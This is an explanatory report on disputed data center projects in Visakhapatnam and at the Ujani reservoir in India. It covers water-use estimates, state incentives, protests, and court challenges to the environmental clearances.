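Opponents have sometimes used lower figures than the government. Sarma estimated that a 1 GW center would need 2.7 to 4.1 million gallons of water a day (10 to 16 MLD), according to The Free Press Journal's *How can Andhra provide millions of gallons a day*. That is less than half of what Viswanathan's figure implies.

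Lokesh has also compared data centers with coal and other thermal power plants. In June he said a 1 GW plant used seven times as much water as a data center of the same size, and in August he said nearly ten times. The June comparison was reasonable if data centers needed only 1 TMC for 6.5 GW. But when his estimate of their water use tripled, the ratio should have fallen to between two and three. At ten times his August figure, a power plant would consume about 15 liters per kWh, three times the upper end of the range in Masanet's review.

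### The water promised from Polavaram

The government's main answer to the shortage is the Polavaram project, a dam and canal system on the Godavari River. Naidu said it could bring up to 100 TMC a year to Visakhapatnam. That is about 16 times what the city says it needs now, and the data centers' 3.5 TMC would be a small part of it. Other official figures are much lower. The project plan allots 23.44 TMC for the city's drinking water and industry, and Viswanathan put the total at about 25 TMC, including 6 TMC for industry.

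The data centers would draw on the industrial share. They would take more than half of it if they use 3.5 TMC, or a third if they use 2 TMC. Viswanathan promised that none of the water set aside for homes would go to them, and Lokesh promised that they would have separate pipelines. If the full 25 TMC arrives, residents could have far more water than they do today, even with the data centers running.

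The timing is less certain. Naidu expects Polavaram to operate by March 2027, and the first data centers should open from 2028. But in August Lokesh said Polavaram would supply the city by gravity "within 18 months", which could mean as late as February 2028. The project has already been delayed for decades. If it is late again, data centers that use evaporation for cooling will open in a city that still can't supply its residents with enough water. The state could avoid this by allowing the centers to start only after the new water reaches the city.

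Desalination would make Reliance less dependent on the river, but Sarma warned that it would increase the demand for electricity and that taxpayers or electricity customers would pay for it. Who pays for the plant is the more important question, because desalinating water for the data centers would add little to their electricity use. Desalinating seawater usually takes 3 to 4 kWh per 1,000 liters, so supplying evaporative cooling for 1.5 GW of data centers would take less than 15 MW.

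### Rs 22,002 crore and 1,725 jobs

Andhra Pradesh offered Google incentives worth up to Rs 22,002 crore, about $2.5 billion at the time. Deeksha Vanguru of the Coalition for AI Regulation, one of the groups opposing the project, called this a tax holiday, but it is separate from the national tax holiday and includes much more than tax relief:

- a 25 percent discount on the land and full exemption from stamp duty and registration charges
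- a subsidy of 10 percent of the cost of plant and machinery, over 10 years
- refunds of state sales tax on construction, up to Rs 2,245 crore
- a discount of Rs 1 per kWh on electricity for up to 15 years, worth at most Rs 4,800 crore
- exemptions from electricity duty and transmission charges, and cheaper water

A 1 GW center running at full load would use up the electricity discount in about five and a half years. The state has also licensed the project to buy and distribute its own power. Rajshekhar expects the public to pay for new power lines and for the canal and pipelines that will bring water to the data centers.

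Singh put the number of permanent jobs at around 500, well below the 1,725 in the clearance papers and closer to the average for one site. The state expects the Google project to create about 188,000 direct and indirect jobs. That is about 109 times the number of permanent jobs in the clearance papers, so nearly all of them would have to come from construction, suppliers and other businesses that the project attracts.

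| Jobs counted | Incentives per job |
|---|---|
| 500 (Singh) | $5 million |
| 1,725 (clearance papers) | $1.5 million |
| 188,000 (state, including indirect jobs) | $13,000 |

The state's case for the incentives depends on wider economic growth. According to the estimate behind its jobs figure, the project would also add Rs 10,518 crore a year to the state's economy between 2028 and 2032. That would exceed the Rs 22,002 crore incentive package in just over two years, but most of it would go to businesses and workers, not to the treasury. If the state collected 7 percent of it in taxes, recovering the value of the package would take about 30 years.

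That calculation may be too harsh, because much of the package consists of charges the state would never have collected if Google had gone elsewhere. The strongest objection is to the parts that use public money or resources, such as the machinery subsidy, cheap land and new infrastructure. Green Visakha, a local environmental group, wants the government to publish its agreements in a white paper, which could show how much of the package falls into each category.

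### From street protests to local elections

More than 100 people protested against the project on July 19, 2026. Marchers that summer, some of them children, carried banners that read "We cannot drink DATA". At a meeting on August 2, activists planned door-to-door campaigns and beach protests, and Green Visakha's founder, Raja Rama Mohan Roy, presented figures on the city's water shortage. Another group, Stop Vizag Data Centres, held a public convention on September 6, where lawyers and specialists in water and energy spoke.

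On October 14, the first anniversary of Google's agreement, about 200 people marched in heavy rain to mark what Green Visakha called a "Black Day for Vizag" (the city's nickname). Mint (2026) reports that the Coalition for AI Regulation and student groups joined them. The march ended with a short street play that portrayed a data center as a devil that divided people by promising jobs. Green Visakha demanded that the state cancel all permissions for data centers in the area and stop construction at Tarluvada and Adavivaram.

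The group's weakest complaint was that the state had ignored a framework for planning data centers from the think tank NITI Aayog. NITI Aayog published that framework on the day of the march, months after the state had approved Google's project, and states don't have to follow it. The group's objections to the lack of an environmental impact assessment and a public hearing are more serious. Legal challenges to the project raise the same objections and also cite how close the site is to a wildlife sanctuary.

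The state told Reuters that protest was a democratic right and that it would respond to legitimate claims. Lokesh said young opponents should have a "voice at the table". Yet Human Rights Forum says that the state's police asked X to remove the group's posts about the project, and that Instagram restricted others. The news site Newslaundry said its video about Dalit land at Tarluvada was blocked in India after 2.6 million views. Police also detained leaders of left-wing parties on their way to meet Dalit families who had lost land.

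Green Visakha plans to ask candidates for mayor and the city council where they stand on data centers before the local elections. The city didn't approve Google's project and probably couldn't cancel it, since the state makes the main decisions. But the city runs the local water supply, so a council that opposed the data centers could at least publish how much water their operators request and receive.

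Earthmovers have already cut into the hill where the farmers at Tarluvada grew cashews and mangoes, and canceling the project would not automatically return their land. Kondamma and Ramakrishna are still visiting government offices to ask for the money, land and jobs that officials promised them.

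## Visakhapatnam: the court cases over environmental approval

Two court cases could still stop or delay part of Google's project around Visakhapatnam. Both challenge the environmental clearance for Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, the site on the edge of the city where an Adani company is building a 512 MW data center. Bolisetty Satyanarayana, an environmental activist, is contesting the clearance in the Andhra Pradesh High Court. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councilor, has appealed to the National Green Tribunal (NGT), India's special court for environmental cases. They argue that the state approved the data center under rules meant for ordinary buildings and never properly studied its effects on a nearby wildlife sanctuary and reservoir.

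### How India approves large buildings

Developers in India need an environmental clearance before they start work on many kinds of large project. The national environment ministry's 2006 EIA Notification lists these projects and sorts them into categories, mainly by size. The category determines who assesses a project and how thoroughly, as The News Minute explains.

| Category | Who decides | Detailed EIA | Public hearing |
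|---|---|---|---|
| A | National environment ministry | Yes | Usually |
| B1 | State authority | Yes | Usually |
| B2 | State authority | No | No |

For Category B projects, a committee of experts reviews the application and advises the state's environment impact assessment authority, which decides. The authority has three members, including a serving state official, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Vanashakti versus Union of India* (2025), a judgment on building projects. The judges called the authority a body of experts and noted that the central government appoints it. E.A.S. Sarma, a former head of the power ministry, told The News Minute that chief ministers nominate the members, who "by-and-large aren't very independent".

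Large buildings have needed clearance since 2004, after the Supreme Court observed that construction damages the environment. The main test is floor area. Under the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's current wording (2025), a project with 20,000 to 150,000 square meters of floor area comes under item 8(a), "building and construction projects". States generally treat these as B2 projects. A project with more floor area, or one covering at least 50 hectares (124 acres), comes under item 8(b), "townships and area development projects", and needs a detailed EIA as a B1 project.

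### Why floor area is a poor test for a data center

The developer's papers for Adavivaram give a floor area of 122,858.74 square meters, according to Human Rights Forum's *Objections to the application of M/s. Vizag Hyperscale Data Center Park Limited*, a letter to the state's expert committee in May 2026. That floor area made the data center a B2 project. An office complex of the same size might need around 10 MW, about a fiftieth of what the data center would draw. Floor area is a reasonable guide to an office block's traffic and sewage, but it reveals almost nothing about a data center's use of power and water.

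The application stated how much power and water the center would need. But without a detailed EIA, nobody had to study where the power and water would come from or how else the center would affect its surroundings. For instance, the papers list 104 diesel generators with a total capacity of 279 MW. Human Rights Forum says they would burn 110,000 liters of diesel an hour, though about 70,000 is more likely, at a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. The application form described the diesel as non-hazardous and present "in small quantities".

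A data center also needs permits under India's air and water pollution laws. These can limit generator exhaust and wastewater, but they are not designed to determine whether a region has enough water and electricity for the project.

The state approved the other two sites, Tarluvada and Rambilli, even faster. Their developers applied on April 9, the expert committee met on April 10, and the authority cleared both on April 18, ten days before the chief minister laid the foundation stone. Each had a floor area of about 149,000 square meters, just under the limit. The conditions The News Minute lists are mild for projects of this size. They include following waste rules, treating effluent, putting solar panels on a third of the roof and planting trees along the approach roads.

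It's legal to design a building to stay just below a limit. Human Rights Forum conceded in April, in *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks*, that "the legal letter may have been followed". Its main complaint then was that the classification had deprived villagers of a study and a hearing. In May it began to argue that the classification itself was unlawful.

### The sanctuary and the Supreme Court's ruling

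That argument depends on how close the Adavivaram site is to the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary. Satyanarayana and the developer's own papers both put the distance at about 860 meters. According to Thyagarajan, in *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*, Rao's appeal puts the site 750 meters from the sanctuary and 470 meters from its eco-sensitive zone, a buffer in which the government restricts development. The developer puts the zone 450 meters away. The two sides probably measured from different points, but the difference hardly matters, because all these figures place the site very close to the sanctuary and outside the zone.

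The EIA Notification contains "General Conditions" for projects near protected areas. A Category B project within a certain distance of a sanctuary becomes Category A, and the national ministry has to assess it. The ministry later reduced this distance from 10 km to 5 km. If this rule applied, the Adavivaram site would be Category A, and so would Tarluvada, which is about 1.5 km from the sanctuary.

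However, the rule doesn't apply to building projects. The ministry amended the notification to say so in 2014, but the Kerala High Court struck down that amendment in 2024 because the final text differed from the published draft. In August 2024 the NGT told the ministry either to apply the General Conditions to buildings or to clarify whether they applied. The ministry made the same amendment again in January 2025, covering both item 8(a) and item 8(b).

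Vanashakti challenged the 2025 amendment in the Supreme Court, which suspended the amendment while it heard the case. A lawyer for the other side said the suspension had stalled 700 projects in Maharashtra alone. On August 5, 2025, the court rejected Vanashakti's argument. The judges pointed out that the 2006 list names the General Conditions next to mines, thermal power plants, ports and many other projects, but not next to buildings. They concluded that the conditions had never applied to buildings. They also accepted that the ministry could not assess every large building in the country and said that state authorities were better equipped to do it.

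The omission seems to have been deliberate. A judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon records a lawyer's argument that officials at a July 2006 meeting chaired by the prime minister left buildings out in order to promote decentralization. The lawyer was citing an earlier Supreme Court case about a park near a bird sanctuary.

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling is a serious problem for both cases, because the high court and the NGT have to follow it. Human Rights Forum, for example, accused the developer of a "material misstatement" for answering "No" to the application form's question about whether the General Conditions applied. Under the ruling, "No" was the right answer for a building project. The distance to the sanctuary can make the project Category A only if a court first decides that a data center is not a building project.

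To win that point, the opponents could argue that the data center belongs under another entry on the list. The General Conditions do apply to thermal power plants and industrial parks. Human Rights Forum describes the generators as a "captive diesel power station", and the Adani companies all have "Data Center Park" in their names. But a court may well hesitate to treat backup generators that would rarely run as a power plant, or to treat the project as an industrial park because of its owners' names.

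The argument could also backfire. Data centers have no entry of their own, so if a court ruled that they are not buildings and fit no other entry, they might not need an environmental clearance at all.

### The 50-hectare limit

The opponents may have a better argument based on the land-area limit, which the Supreme Court's ruling does not affect. The developer's papers for Adavivaram describe a site of 119.4 acres (48.3 hectares), just under the 50-hectare limit for a detailed EIA, but the state allotted 160 acres (about 65 hectares). *AP govt modifies sale agreements for land*, in The New Indian Express, lists the allotments for all three sites, and each is well over the limit.

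| Site | Floor area (square meters) | Land allotted (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit above which a detailed EIA is required | 150,000 | 50 |
| Tarluvada | about 149,000 | 108 |
| Rambilli | about 149,000 | 71, later cut to 65 |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | 122,859 | 65 |

If the whole allotment counts, all three data centers should have had a detailed EIA. The developer could answer that it applied to build on only part of each site, or that a data center is neither a township nor an area development project. The first answer would be less convincing if the company plans to build on the rest later. The Tarluvada clearance refers to "Phase-I", which suggests more phases will follow. Human Rights Forum pointed out the two different areas for Adavivaram in its May letter, but press reports of the court hearings don't mention the 50-hectare limit.

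Sarma told the national environment ministry that the state had divided one project into pieces to avoid a stricter assessment, according to The Free Press Journal. Together the three data centers have about 421,000 square meters of floor space, almost three times the limit. Adani Infra owns all three companies, and the state allotted the land for a single Google project. But the sites are far apart, and each would need its own buildings and approvals in any case. Sarma's argument is strongest for water and electricity, because all three sites would depend on the same regional supplies.

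Even if the opponents won their argument about land area, they might get an environmental impact assessment (EIA) without a public hearing, because the 2006 notification generally exempts both buildings and townships from public consultation. Amazon's data center in Thane had an EIA, presumably because its floor area is above the limit, but residents there still say nobody consulted them.

### The high court case

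Satyanarayana is national convenor of Jal Biradari, a water conservation network. In his public interest litigation (PIL), a case anyone may bring on behalf of the public, he asks the high court to cancel the environmental clearance and the allotment of the temple's land, according to The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026). He also wants construction to stop until the government completes comprehensive environmental studies.

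At a hearing on August 24, his lawyer, Virag Gupta, asked the court to freeze the situation on the ground until it had heard the case. The judges did not grant this request. They told the state to ensure that all work had the necessary permissions, remarking that "environmental clearances cannot be given a go by", according to Mint's *HC asks Andhra govt to check if Google-Adani data centre has legal*. The state assured the court that it was acting within the law and taking care to protect the environment. The court recorded this assurance in its order, according to Pratap's *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*.

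Gupta's most interesting argument was that the state had cleared "only" the building and not the data center that would operate inside it. This avoids some of the difficulty with the Supreme Court's ruling, because he can accept that the project is a building and still argue that the authority had to consider what 512 MW of computers would do. The state answers that it classified the project by floor area, as the notification requires, and that Category B projects fall under state authorities. The state probably has the better case on the wording of the rules, but Gupta could still win if he shows that the authority ignored effects that even a B2 assessment should cover, such as how the center would get rid of its heat.

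Some of his other points are weaker. He said Google's name did not appear in the clearances, which is unsurprising because an Adani company applied for them. Another objection in the petition is that the data centers won't store or process Indian data. That may be a good argument against the national tax holiday, but it has little to do with an environmental clearance.

Separately, Gupta argues that an earlier court order bars anyone from disposing of the temple's land without the high court's permission. The state says the temple has only leased the land. If the earlier order covers leases as well as sales, Satyanarayana could win on this point even if the environmental clearance is valid.

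The case continued in September before Chief Justice Lisa Gill and Justice Balaji Medamalli (Verma, 2026, *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam*). Gill had sat with a different judge in August.

### What "at its own risk and cost" means

On October 6 the court let the Adani company continue, but "at its own risk and cost" and subject to the final decision. It added that any investment in the meantime "shall not vest any equities" in the company. Mint explains that the company therefore can't later cite money spent or work done as a reason to save the project.

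"Equities" here are claims based on fairness. A developer that loses a case after putting up most of a building can argue that tearing it down would be unfair and wasteful, and courts sometimes let such buildings stand. Under the October order, the company cannot use that argument if it loses. The order should also make lenders more careful, since a loss in court could leave them financing a site where building is prohibited.

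The order has limits, though. It names only the Adani company, so the state could still argue that canceling the project would harm the public by depriving it of jobs and investment. The money at risk on the site may also still be modest, since the work in October consisted of demolition, leveling, tree cutting and building a boundary wall. Opponents consider this early work the most harmful part, because a developer can't easily restore a hillside or a stream after leveling the land. The order protects the court's power to cancel the project in a year's time, but it doesn't stop tree cutting before then.

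### The appeal to the National Green Tribunal

Rao is appealing the clearance that the state authority granted on June 10, 2026, for the Rs 17,700 crore (about $1.9 billion) data center. Retired judge Pushpa Sathyanarayana and expert member Prashant Gargava are hearing the appeal. The tribunal can examine the science more closely than a high court normally would, and it can cancel a clearance, send it back for further study or add conditions.

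Like Satyanarayana, Rao argues that the sanctuary's proximity required an assessment by the national ministry, and he faces the same difficulty with the Supreme Court's ruling. His appeal also has grounds that don't depend on the category, and the main one concerns the city's nearly dry Mudasarlova reservoir. Rao says the site is directly uphill from the reservoir and that excavation could block seven natural streams that feed it. He also says the authority granted the clearance without an independent study of the streams or of the area that drains into the reservoir.

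Two days after the clearance, Human Rights Forum made a similar complaint in *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova*, calling the document "conspicuously silent" on the catchment. If that is accurate, the omission is probably the opponents' strongest point. The NGT's founding law requires the tribunal to apply the precautionary principle, under which the developer of a project that could seriously damage the environment may have to show that it is safe. In that case, Rao would need to show only that the streams exist, that the risk is credible and that nobody studied it properly.

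The state and the developer would have to produce evidence that the experts considered drainage. Google's promise to preserve natural drainage suggests that engineers have mapped the streams. If the committee saw such a map and set conditions to protect the flow, the appeal would be much weaker. If not, the tribunal could order a hydrological study, which would cost very little compared with $1.9 billion.

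Rao also questions the divisional forest officer's May 8 permission to clear "forest growth" on 160 acres next to the reservoir. India's forest conservation law requires the national government's approval to use forest land for other purposes, and Rao says the developer never obtained it. Human Rights Forum's *Brazen Illegalities at Proposed Adavivaram Data Center* makes the same allegation.

The central question is whether the land legally counts as forest. Land can qualify because of the trees on it, even if no official map shows a forest there, and a permit to clear forest growth suggests that there were plenty of trees. A similar question arises at Tarluvada. In its clearance for that site, the state acknowledged that nearly 90 percent of the land overlaps with a reserve forest, but then relied on a survey map that showed none.

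The date when work began could also matter. Members of Human Rights Forum visited the Adavivaram site on May 18, more than three weeks before the clearance, and reported seeing people cut vegetation, level the ground and lay a temporary road. The group says such work had been going on since at least February. Developers are not allowed to prepare land for a project in any category before they have a clearance, so dated photographs or satellite images could prove a violation. However, a court might impose a fine and leave the clearance in place.

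The appeal also criticizes the expert committee for examining the project in a single meeting. That alone isn't unlawful, and one meeting is enough for some simple applications, but this project had drawn detailed written objections by May 19, including a request from Human Rights Forum to speak in person. The minutes should show whether the committee considered them.

The tribunal asked the national government to respond and listed the next hearing for October 26. As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported what happened at that hearing or any later order in either case. Such appeals can take a long time. In a challenge to a planned airport at Puri, another bench scheduled its next hearing for February 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NGT notice to Centre, Odisha government on Puri airport green clearances*.

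### What a ruling would mean for other data centers

A win for Rao on the streams or the forest would have little direct effect beyond the Adavivaram site, and might not even affect Tarluvada and Rambilli, because those problems are specific to the land. An appeal to the NGT is normally due within 30 days of the decision, and the tribunal can allow at most another 60. For the clearances of April 18, the full 90 days probably ended in July, although a high court petition does not have the same fixed deadline.

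A ruling on classification would matter much more. If the high court decided that all the land allotted to a project counts toward the 50-hectare limit, developers of large campuses in Andhra Pradesh would need a detailed EIA for each one. That could affect Reliance's planned 1.5 GW cluster and much of the 6 GW the state hopes to attract. Authorities in other states would not have to follow the ruling, but opponents there would cite it. The losing side could appeal to the Supreme Court.

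If the state wins on floor area, other developers could avoid a detailed EIA by keeping each building under 150,000 square meters and each application under 50 hectares, however much power the computers use. This would become easier as AI hardware gets denser, because developers could fit more megawatts into the same floor space. The environment ministry could close the gap without waiting for a court by adding data centers to the list with a limit in megawatts. In April, Human Rights Forum asked the ministry to create a separate category for them.

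Google and the state say the project complies with the rules (Pandey, *Google's $15 Billion Andhra Pradesh Data Centre Project Faces Water, Wildlife Concerns*). They have continued to expand their plans while the cases are pending. On December 2, Lokesh, the state's IT minister, announced that Google would also set up a hardware assembly unit and a logistics hub in Visakhapatnam. He said the company had agreed to pay for a dedicated power transmission network (ETV Bharat, *Google To Set Up AI Hub In Andhra Pradesh's Visakhapatnam*, 2026). That would answer one of the critics' main worries, about who pays for new power lines, but the promise came from talks between Google and a minister almost six months after the environmental clearance.

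## Ujani: farmers and fishermen against a data center at a reservoir

The data center planned beside the Ujani reservoir, on the Bhima River in Maharashtra, is at a much earlier stage than Amazon's and Google's. The state and the developers have signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent, and are still arranging the land. Since the protests began, the developers have dropped two of the project's four main parts. But officials' and protesters' estimates of the data center's water use still differ by as much as 20-fold, and neither side's figure fits the cooling system that officials describe.

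### The April memorandum

Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis presided over the signing on April 16, 2026. The project was worth 1.65 trillion rupees (roughly $18 billion). FinTech BizNews' *Maha To Get Investment Of Rs1.65 Tn In RE, AI Infra* (2026) lists the cost and the promised jobs for each part.

| Part | Cost (Rs crore) | Permanent jobs | Construction jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 GW data center | 113,907 | 750–1,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
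| 2 GW of floating solar panels, with batteries | 14,976 | 500 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Green hydrogen plant | 3,071 | 450–1,000 | not given |
| Small nuclear reactor, twin units | 33,200 | 300 | 2,000 |

The developers are JW Global, an Indian group founded by Jaydeep Wankhede, and The Seed Consortium Partners, a set of technology and investment companies. One of these is Haffner Energy, a French company that makes hydrogen from plant waste. In a statement published by Gas Processing News in *Consortium signs landmark €15-B MoU infrastructure and clean technology project investments* (2026), Haffner called JW Global a global conglomerate and put the data center at 4 GW. The figure is probably a typo for 1.4 GW, since the statement gives the same cost. JW Global said at the time that all the required studies would start soon, so the state signed before anyone had completed them.

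JW Global's record is hard to judge. The Free Press Journal's *JW Global Unveils Mega Ujani Dam Project*, which covers the company's own presentation, mentions no data center the company has built and no customer for this one. Amazon and Google are building for their own use, whereas JW Global would have to persuade lenders and tenants to back a $12 billion data center. The company plans a first phase of 500 MW and wants to reach 1.4 GW by 2031. It may never reach that size, but the state could still reserve land and water for the full project.

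### The people who fish and farm at Ujani

The dam supplies drinking water and hydropower, and Sutar's *Ujani Dam Investment* cites central government data showing that it can irrigate about 157,000 hectares. It also supports a large fishery. Thousands of farmers, some of them from tribal communities, lost their fields when the state built the dam, and many turned to fishing. Nandkumar Nagare, who chairs a statewide fishermen's action committee, told Kurale of The Indian Express that more than 30,000 people in three districts now depend on fishing and related work such as transport and marketing.

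Well before the data center became the main issue, the fishermen were protesting against the solar panels and a separate plan to give a private contractor the fishing rights. In August their committee called for a three-day halt to fishing. Sakal's *उजनीतील सौरऊर्जा प्रकल्प, खासगी मच्छिमारी ठेका रद्द करा* reports the committee's claim that Rs 2 crore (about $215,000) a year in public money had greatly increased the catch over the previous three years. A contractor could therefore profit from improvements the public had paid for.

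On August 31, hundreds of fishermen and their families gathered at Palasdev village, and many stood in the reservoir for over two hours. Nagnath Khadtare, an engineer at the dam, responded that both plans were at an early stage and that the state had not chosen a contractor, according to The Indian Express' *Pune Ujani Dam protest* (2026). The protesters went home after officials promised a meeting within 15 days.

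### Eviction notices on state land

Saurabh Arkile, a farmer and member of the Ujani Dam Conservation Committee, told Hindustan Times that local people learned of the data center project only when eviction notices arrived. The notices went to farmers cultivating irrigation department land and to people living in the Bhimanagar colony, near the dam. Residents then read online about opposition to data centers in other countries and began to worry about water.

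Officials say that the project will take no private farmland. The first phase would use 415.75 acres of government land in three places on both sides of the river, and a second phase might add 174 acres if the forest department agrees. (NDTV gives 568 hectares, which is more than three times the first-phase area and may be a mistake for acres.)

The officials' statement and Arkile's account can both be true, because a family can farm a field for years without owning it. If the state clears the field, the family loses its income even though no private land has changed hands. "No private farmland" is therefore a poor guide to how many people will have to leave. In Visakhapatnam, the state at least offered people without title half as much per acre as those with it. At Ujani, officials have talked publicly about owners but said little about what the people who received notices would get.

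Sutar reports that the state originally acquired about 400 acres of the land for resettlement, presumably of families displaced by the dam. If some of those families never received the land they were due, they have a stronger claim to it than a data center company does. The state could publish a list of who was entitled to land, who received it and who uses these plots now.

### The highway blockade and the BJP's reply

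On October 31, farmers and fishermen from four districts blocked the Pune-Solapur highway for nearly four hours. Rohit Pawar, a state legislator from the opposition NCP (SP), led the protest with Dhairyasheel Mohite-Patil, the area's member of parliament. Mohite-Patil said opponents would not allow a foundation-stone ceremony and wanted the government to officially cancel the project.

Pawar asked for a written promise that in a severe drought the state would cut off the data center before it cut drinking water or irrigation, The Free Press Journal reports. The request is reasonable because a data center needs roughly the same amount of water every day, while the reservoir's supply depends on the monsoon. He also complained that Maharashtra was getting data centers while semiconductor factories, which employ more people, went to Gujarat.

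His claim that temperatures could rise by 4 to 5 °C within 10 km is almost certainly wrong. The heat from 1.4 GW, spread over that area, comes to about 4.5 watts per square meter, or 2 percent of average sunlight.

The BJP, Modi's party, held a sit-in in Solapur the same day to support the data center. Its leaders said the project could bring large investment and jobs, and urged people to understand the facts before opposing it. Sachin Kalyanshetti, a BJP state legislator, accused Pawar of obstructing development on the basis of half-finished research, according to Sakal's *Ujani Project*.

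### Why the hydrogen plant and the reactor went

The district collector, S. Karthikeyan, the area's senior government administrator, said JW Global had told the state it would drop the hydrogen plant and the reactor. Hindustan Times reported that mass protests had forced the decision. But Karthikeyan told NDTV that the hydrogen plant was being dropped because of technical problems and possible pollution. He said the reactor was completely ruled out and the project was being scaled back to protect local interests.

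The blockade probably did not prompt the decision to cancel the two parts. Pawar was already disputing a government press release announcing their cancellation that day, according to Patrika's *उजनी बांध पर प्रोजेक्ट को लेकर आर-पार की लड़ाई*. He pointed out that both parts were still in the memorandum and accused the government of giving false information. But the fishermen had been protesting since August, and Pawar had announced two days before the blockade that he would join the October demonstration, so officials had a reason to remove the most alarming parts before the crowds arrived.

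The developers also gave up relatively little. The hydrogen plant was about 2 percent of the planned investment and the reactor 20 percent, and before the cancellation Sutar had already described a first phase without either. The protests most likely hastened the end of two parts that were difficult anyway. The letter from JW Global might show how much the protests mattered, but nobody has published it.

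Without the reactor, the source of the data center's power is less clear. The district administration says the solar plant will run the data center by day and charge batteries for the night. Solar plants in India produce about a fifth of their full capacity on average, so 2,000 MW of panels would supply around 400 MW. That could cover most of a 500 MW first phase but less than a third of 1,400 MW. A 1,400 MW data center would leave at most 600 MW for charging batteries, even at noon. Karthikeyan also told NDTV that the center would draw power from a high-voltage grid line, which it would clearly need. He said this would not affect the supply to farms and homes, but as in Mumbai, farms and homes would still share power stations with the data center.

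### 0.42 TMC or 9

Pawar said the data center alone would need 9 TMC of water a year (1 TMC is 28.3 billion liters), while Arkile estimated 8 TMC for all four original parts of the project together. By contrast, JW Global asked the state to reserve 0.40 TMC, and the administration expects the project to use 0.42 TMC, according to Hindustan Times' *Ujani AI data centre to use just 0.42 TMC water annually*. Officials have also given an upper limit of 0.50 TMC, and in another report Karthikeyan put the use at 0.53 TMC.

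A 1.4 GW center running at full load would evaporate about 0.64 TMC of water a year, by the rule of thumb for cooling towers. Flushing the towers would raise its total use to between 0.81 and 0.87 TMC. For a planned AI center in Indonesia, the Jakarta Post's *Can Central Java afford the water cost of AI?* (2026) calculates that 200 MW would evaporate 4.8 to 9.1 million liters a day. At 1.4 GW, that would be 0.43 to 0.82 TMC a year, a range that includes the rule-of-thumb estimate.

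| Estimate for 1.4 GW | TMC a year | Liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Google's request at Adavivaram, scaled up | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Etamsetti's figure for dry coolers, scaled up | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| JW Global and officials | 0.40–0.53 | 0.9–1.2 |
| The Jakarta Post, scaled up | 0.43–0.82 | 1.0–1.9 |
| Rule of thumb, evaporation only | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| Rule of thumb, with flushing | 0.81–0.87 | 1.9–2.0 |
| Protesters | 7–9 | 16–21 |

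The protesters' figure is more than ten times too high for the data center alone, and it is also too high for the whole original project. The data center and the reactor would together need about 2.6 TMC if the data center used the most water-intensive common design, at 2.9 liters per kWh, and each of the reactor's two units produced 440 MW and used 5 liters per kWh, the top of the range for power stations. The hydrogen plant would add very little.

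The high figures may come from the unreliable national estimate of 150 billion liters (5.3 TMC) a year for about 1.5 GW of data centers. Anyone who applied that estimate to Ujani would get about 5 TMC. Karthikeyan said the "general perception" was 5 to 6 TMC.

The official figure is much more plausible, but it doesn't fit what officials say about the cooling. They first described "closed-loop, direct-to-chip" cooling, which can still rely on an outdoor tower that evaporates water. Karthikeyan then told NDTV that the system would be "closed-loop dry cooling". Filling such a system for the first time would take less than a thousandth of a TMC for 1.4 GW. If the Ujani center used water at the rate Google's partner requested for Adavivaram, it would use about a fortieth of what officials expect.

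The center would evaporate 0.42 to 0.53 TMC if it used cooling towers and ran at a realistic average of 65 to 80 percent of full load. JW Global also plans to treat and reuse all its wastewater. That would avoid most of the losses from flushing, but a dry system would produce little wastewater to reuse. There are more innocent explanations. The company may have asked for far more water than it needs, or may plan to spray water on its coolers only in hot weather. The reservation might also date from the original plan and include water for the reactor, though in that case it should have fallen when the reactor was dropped.

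If the center really will use dry cooling, the state could cut the water reservation to about 0.1 TMC and write that limit into the center's permits without any loss to JW Global.

Karthikeyan estimates that even the official amount, 0.42 TMC, would be only around 1 percent of the dam's storage. It would cover about 1,200 hectares with a meter of water, less than 1 percent of the area the dam can irrigate. But it is also as much as about 240,000 people use at home in a year, and Nagare says people in Solapur already get water only once every five days.

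### Whether the solar panels would save more water than the center uses

Karthikeyan's main answer on water is that the panels will shade the reservoir and reduce evaporation by 0.5 to 1.25 TMC a year, more than the state would allocate to the data center. That equals 47 to 118 cm of water a year across the 3,000 hectares the panels would occupy. Open reservoirs in hot, dry parts of India can lose 1.5 to 2.5 meters a year to evaporation, so the claim sounds plausible, but officials have not backed it with a measured rate for Ujani.

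However, the panels would not cover the whole 3,000 hectares. Modern panels produce about 200 watts per square meter in full sun, so 2,000 MW of them would cover about 1,000 hectares. If only the water directly beneath them stopped evaporating, saving 0.5 TMC would mean preventing 1.4 meters of evaporation, close to everything that evaporates there. Saving 1.25 TMC would mean preventing 3.5 meters, more than the reservoir is likely to lose. Floats and walkways would cover more water, and the panels would shelter some of the gaps from wind, but the real saving is probably still near the bottom of the official range, about equal to what officials say the data center would use.

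The state's promise to the fishermen also conflicts with the aim of reducing evaporation. Karthikeyan said the panels would float in patches, with gaps for boats and fish breeding grounds. Wider gaps would let more water evaporate.

The water saving would come from the solar plant, which the state could build without a data center. Farmers and towns would then keep all of the water. If both go ahead, the state would have to make sure the panels are in place before the data center starts drawing on the reservoir. Otherwise, the center would at first use water before the panels had saved any.

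### What the fishermen stand to lose

Officials emphasize that 91 percent of the reservoir would remain open. That figure applies when the reservoir is full, at 33,630 hectares. By early summer the water can cover much less, but the panels would take up the same area. If the surface shrank by half, they would occupy 18 percent of it. The administration wants to put the panels in deeper water, which suits them, but in a dry year that may be where the fish and the boats are.

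Nitin Dole, who runs a bird guide and safari service on the reservoir, expects smaller catches and says that solar panels on the water would make it difficult for boats to get around. He also fears for the flamingos that attract tourists. He says the number of eagle species he saw at a nearby grassland fell from about 15 to four in areas with solar projects. This is one guide's observation, and panels affect birds differently on grassland than on water, but it would be easy to count the birds at Ujani before any construction.

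The administration says enough sunlight will reach the water to maintain its oxygen. That depends on how densely the panels cover each patch, so a trial on a small part of the reservoir, with the fishermen recording their catches, would be more convincing than a general assurance. Nagare told Hindustan Times that the fishermen don't believe the administration's claims and will raise their objections at the public hearings.

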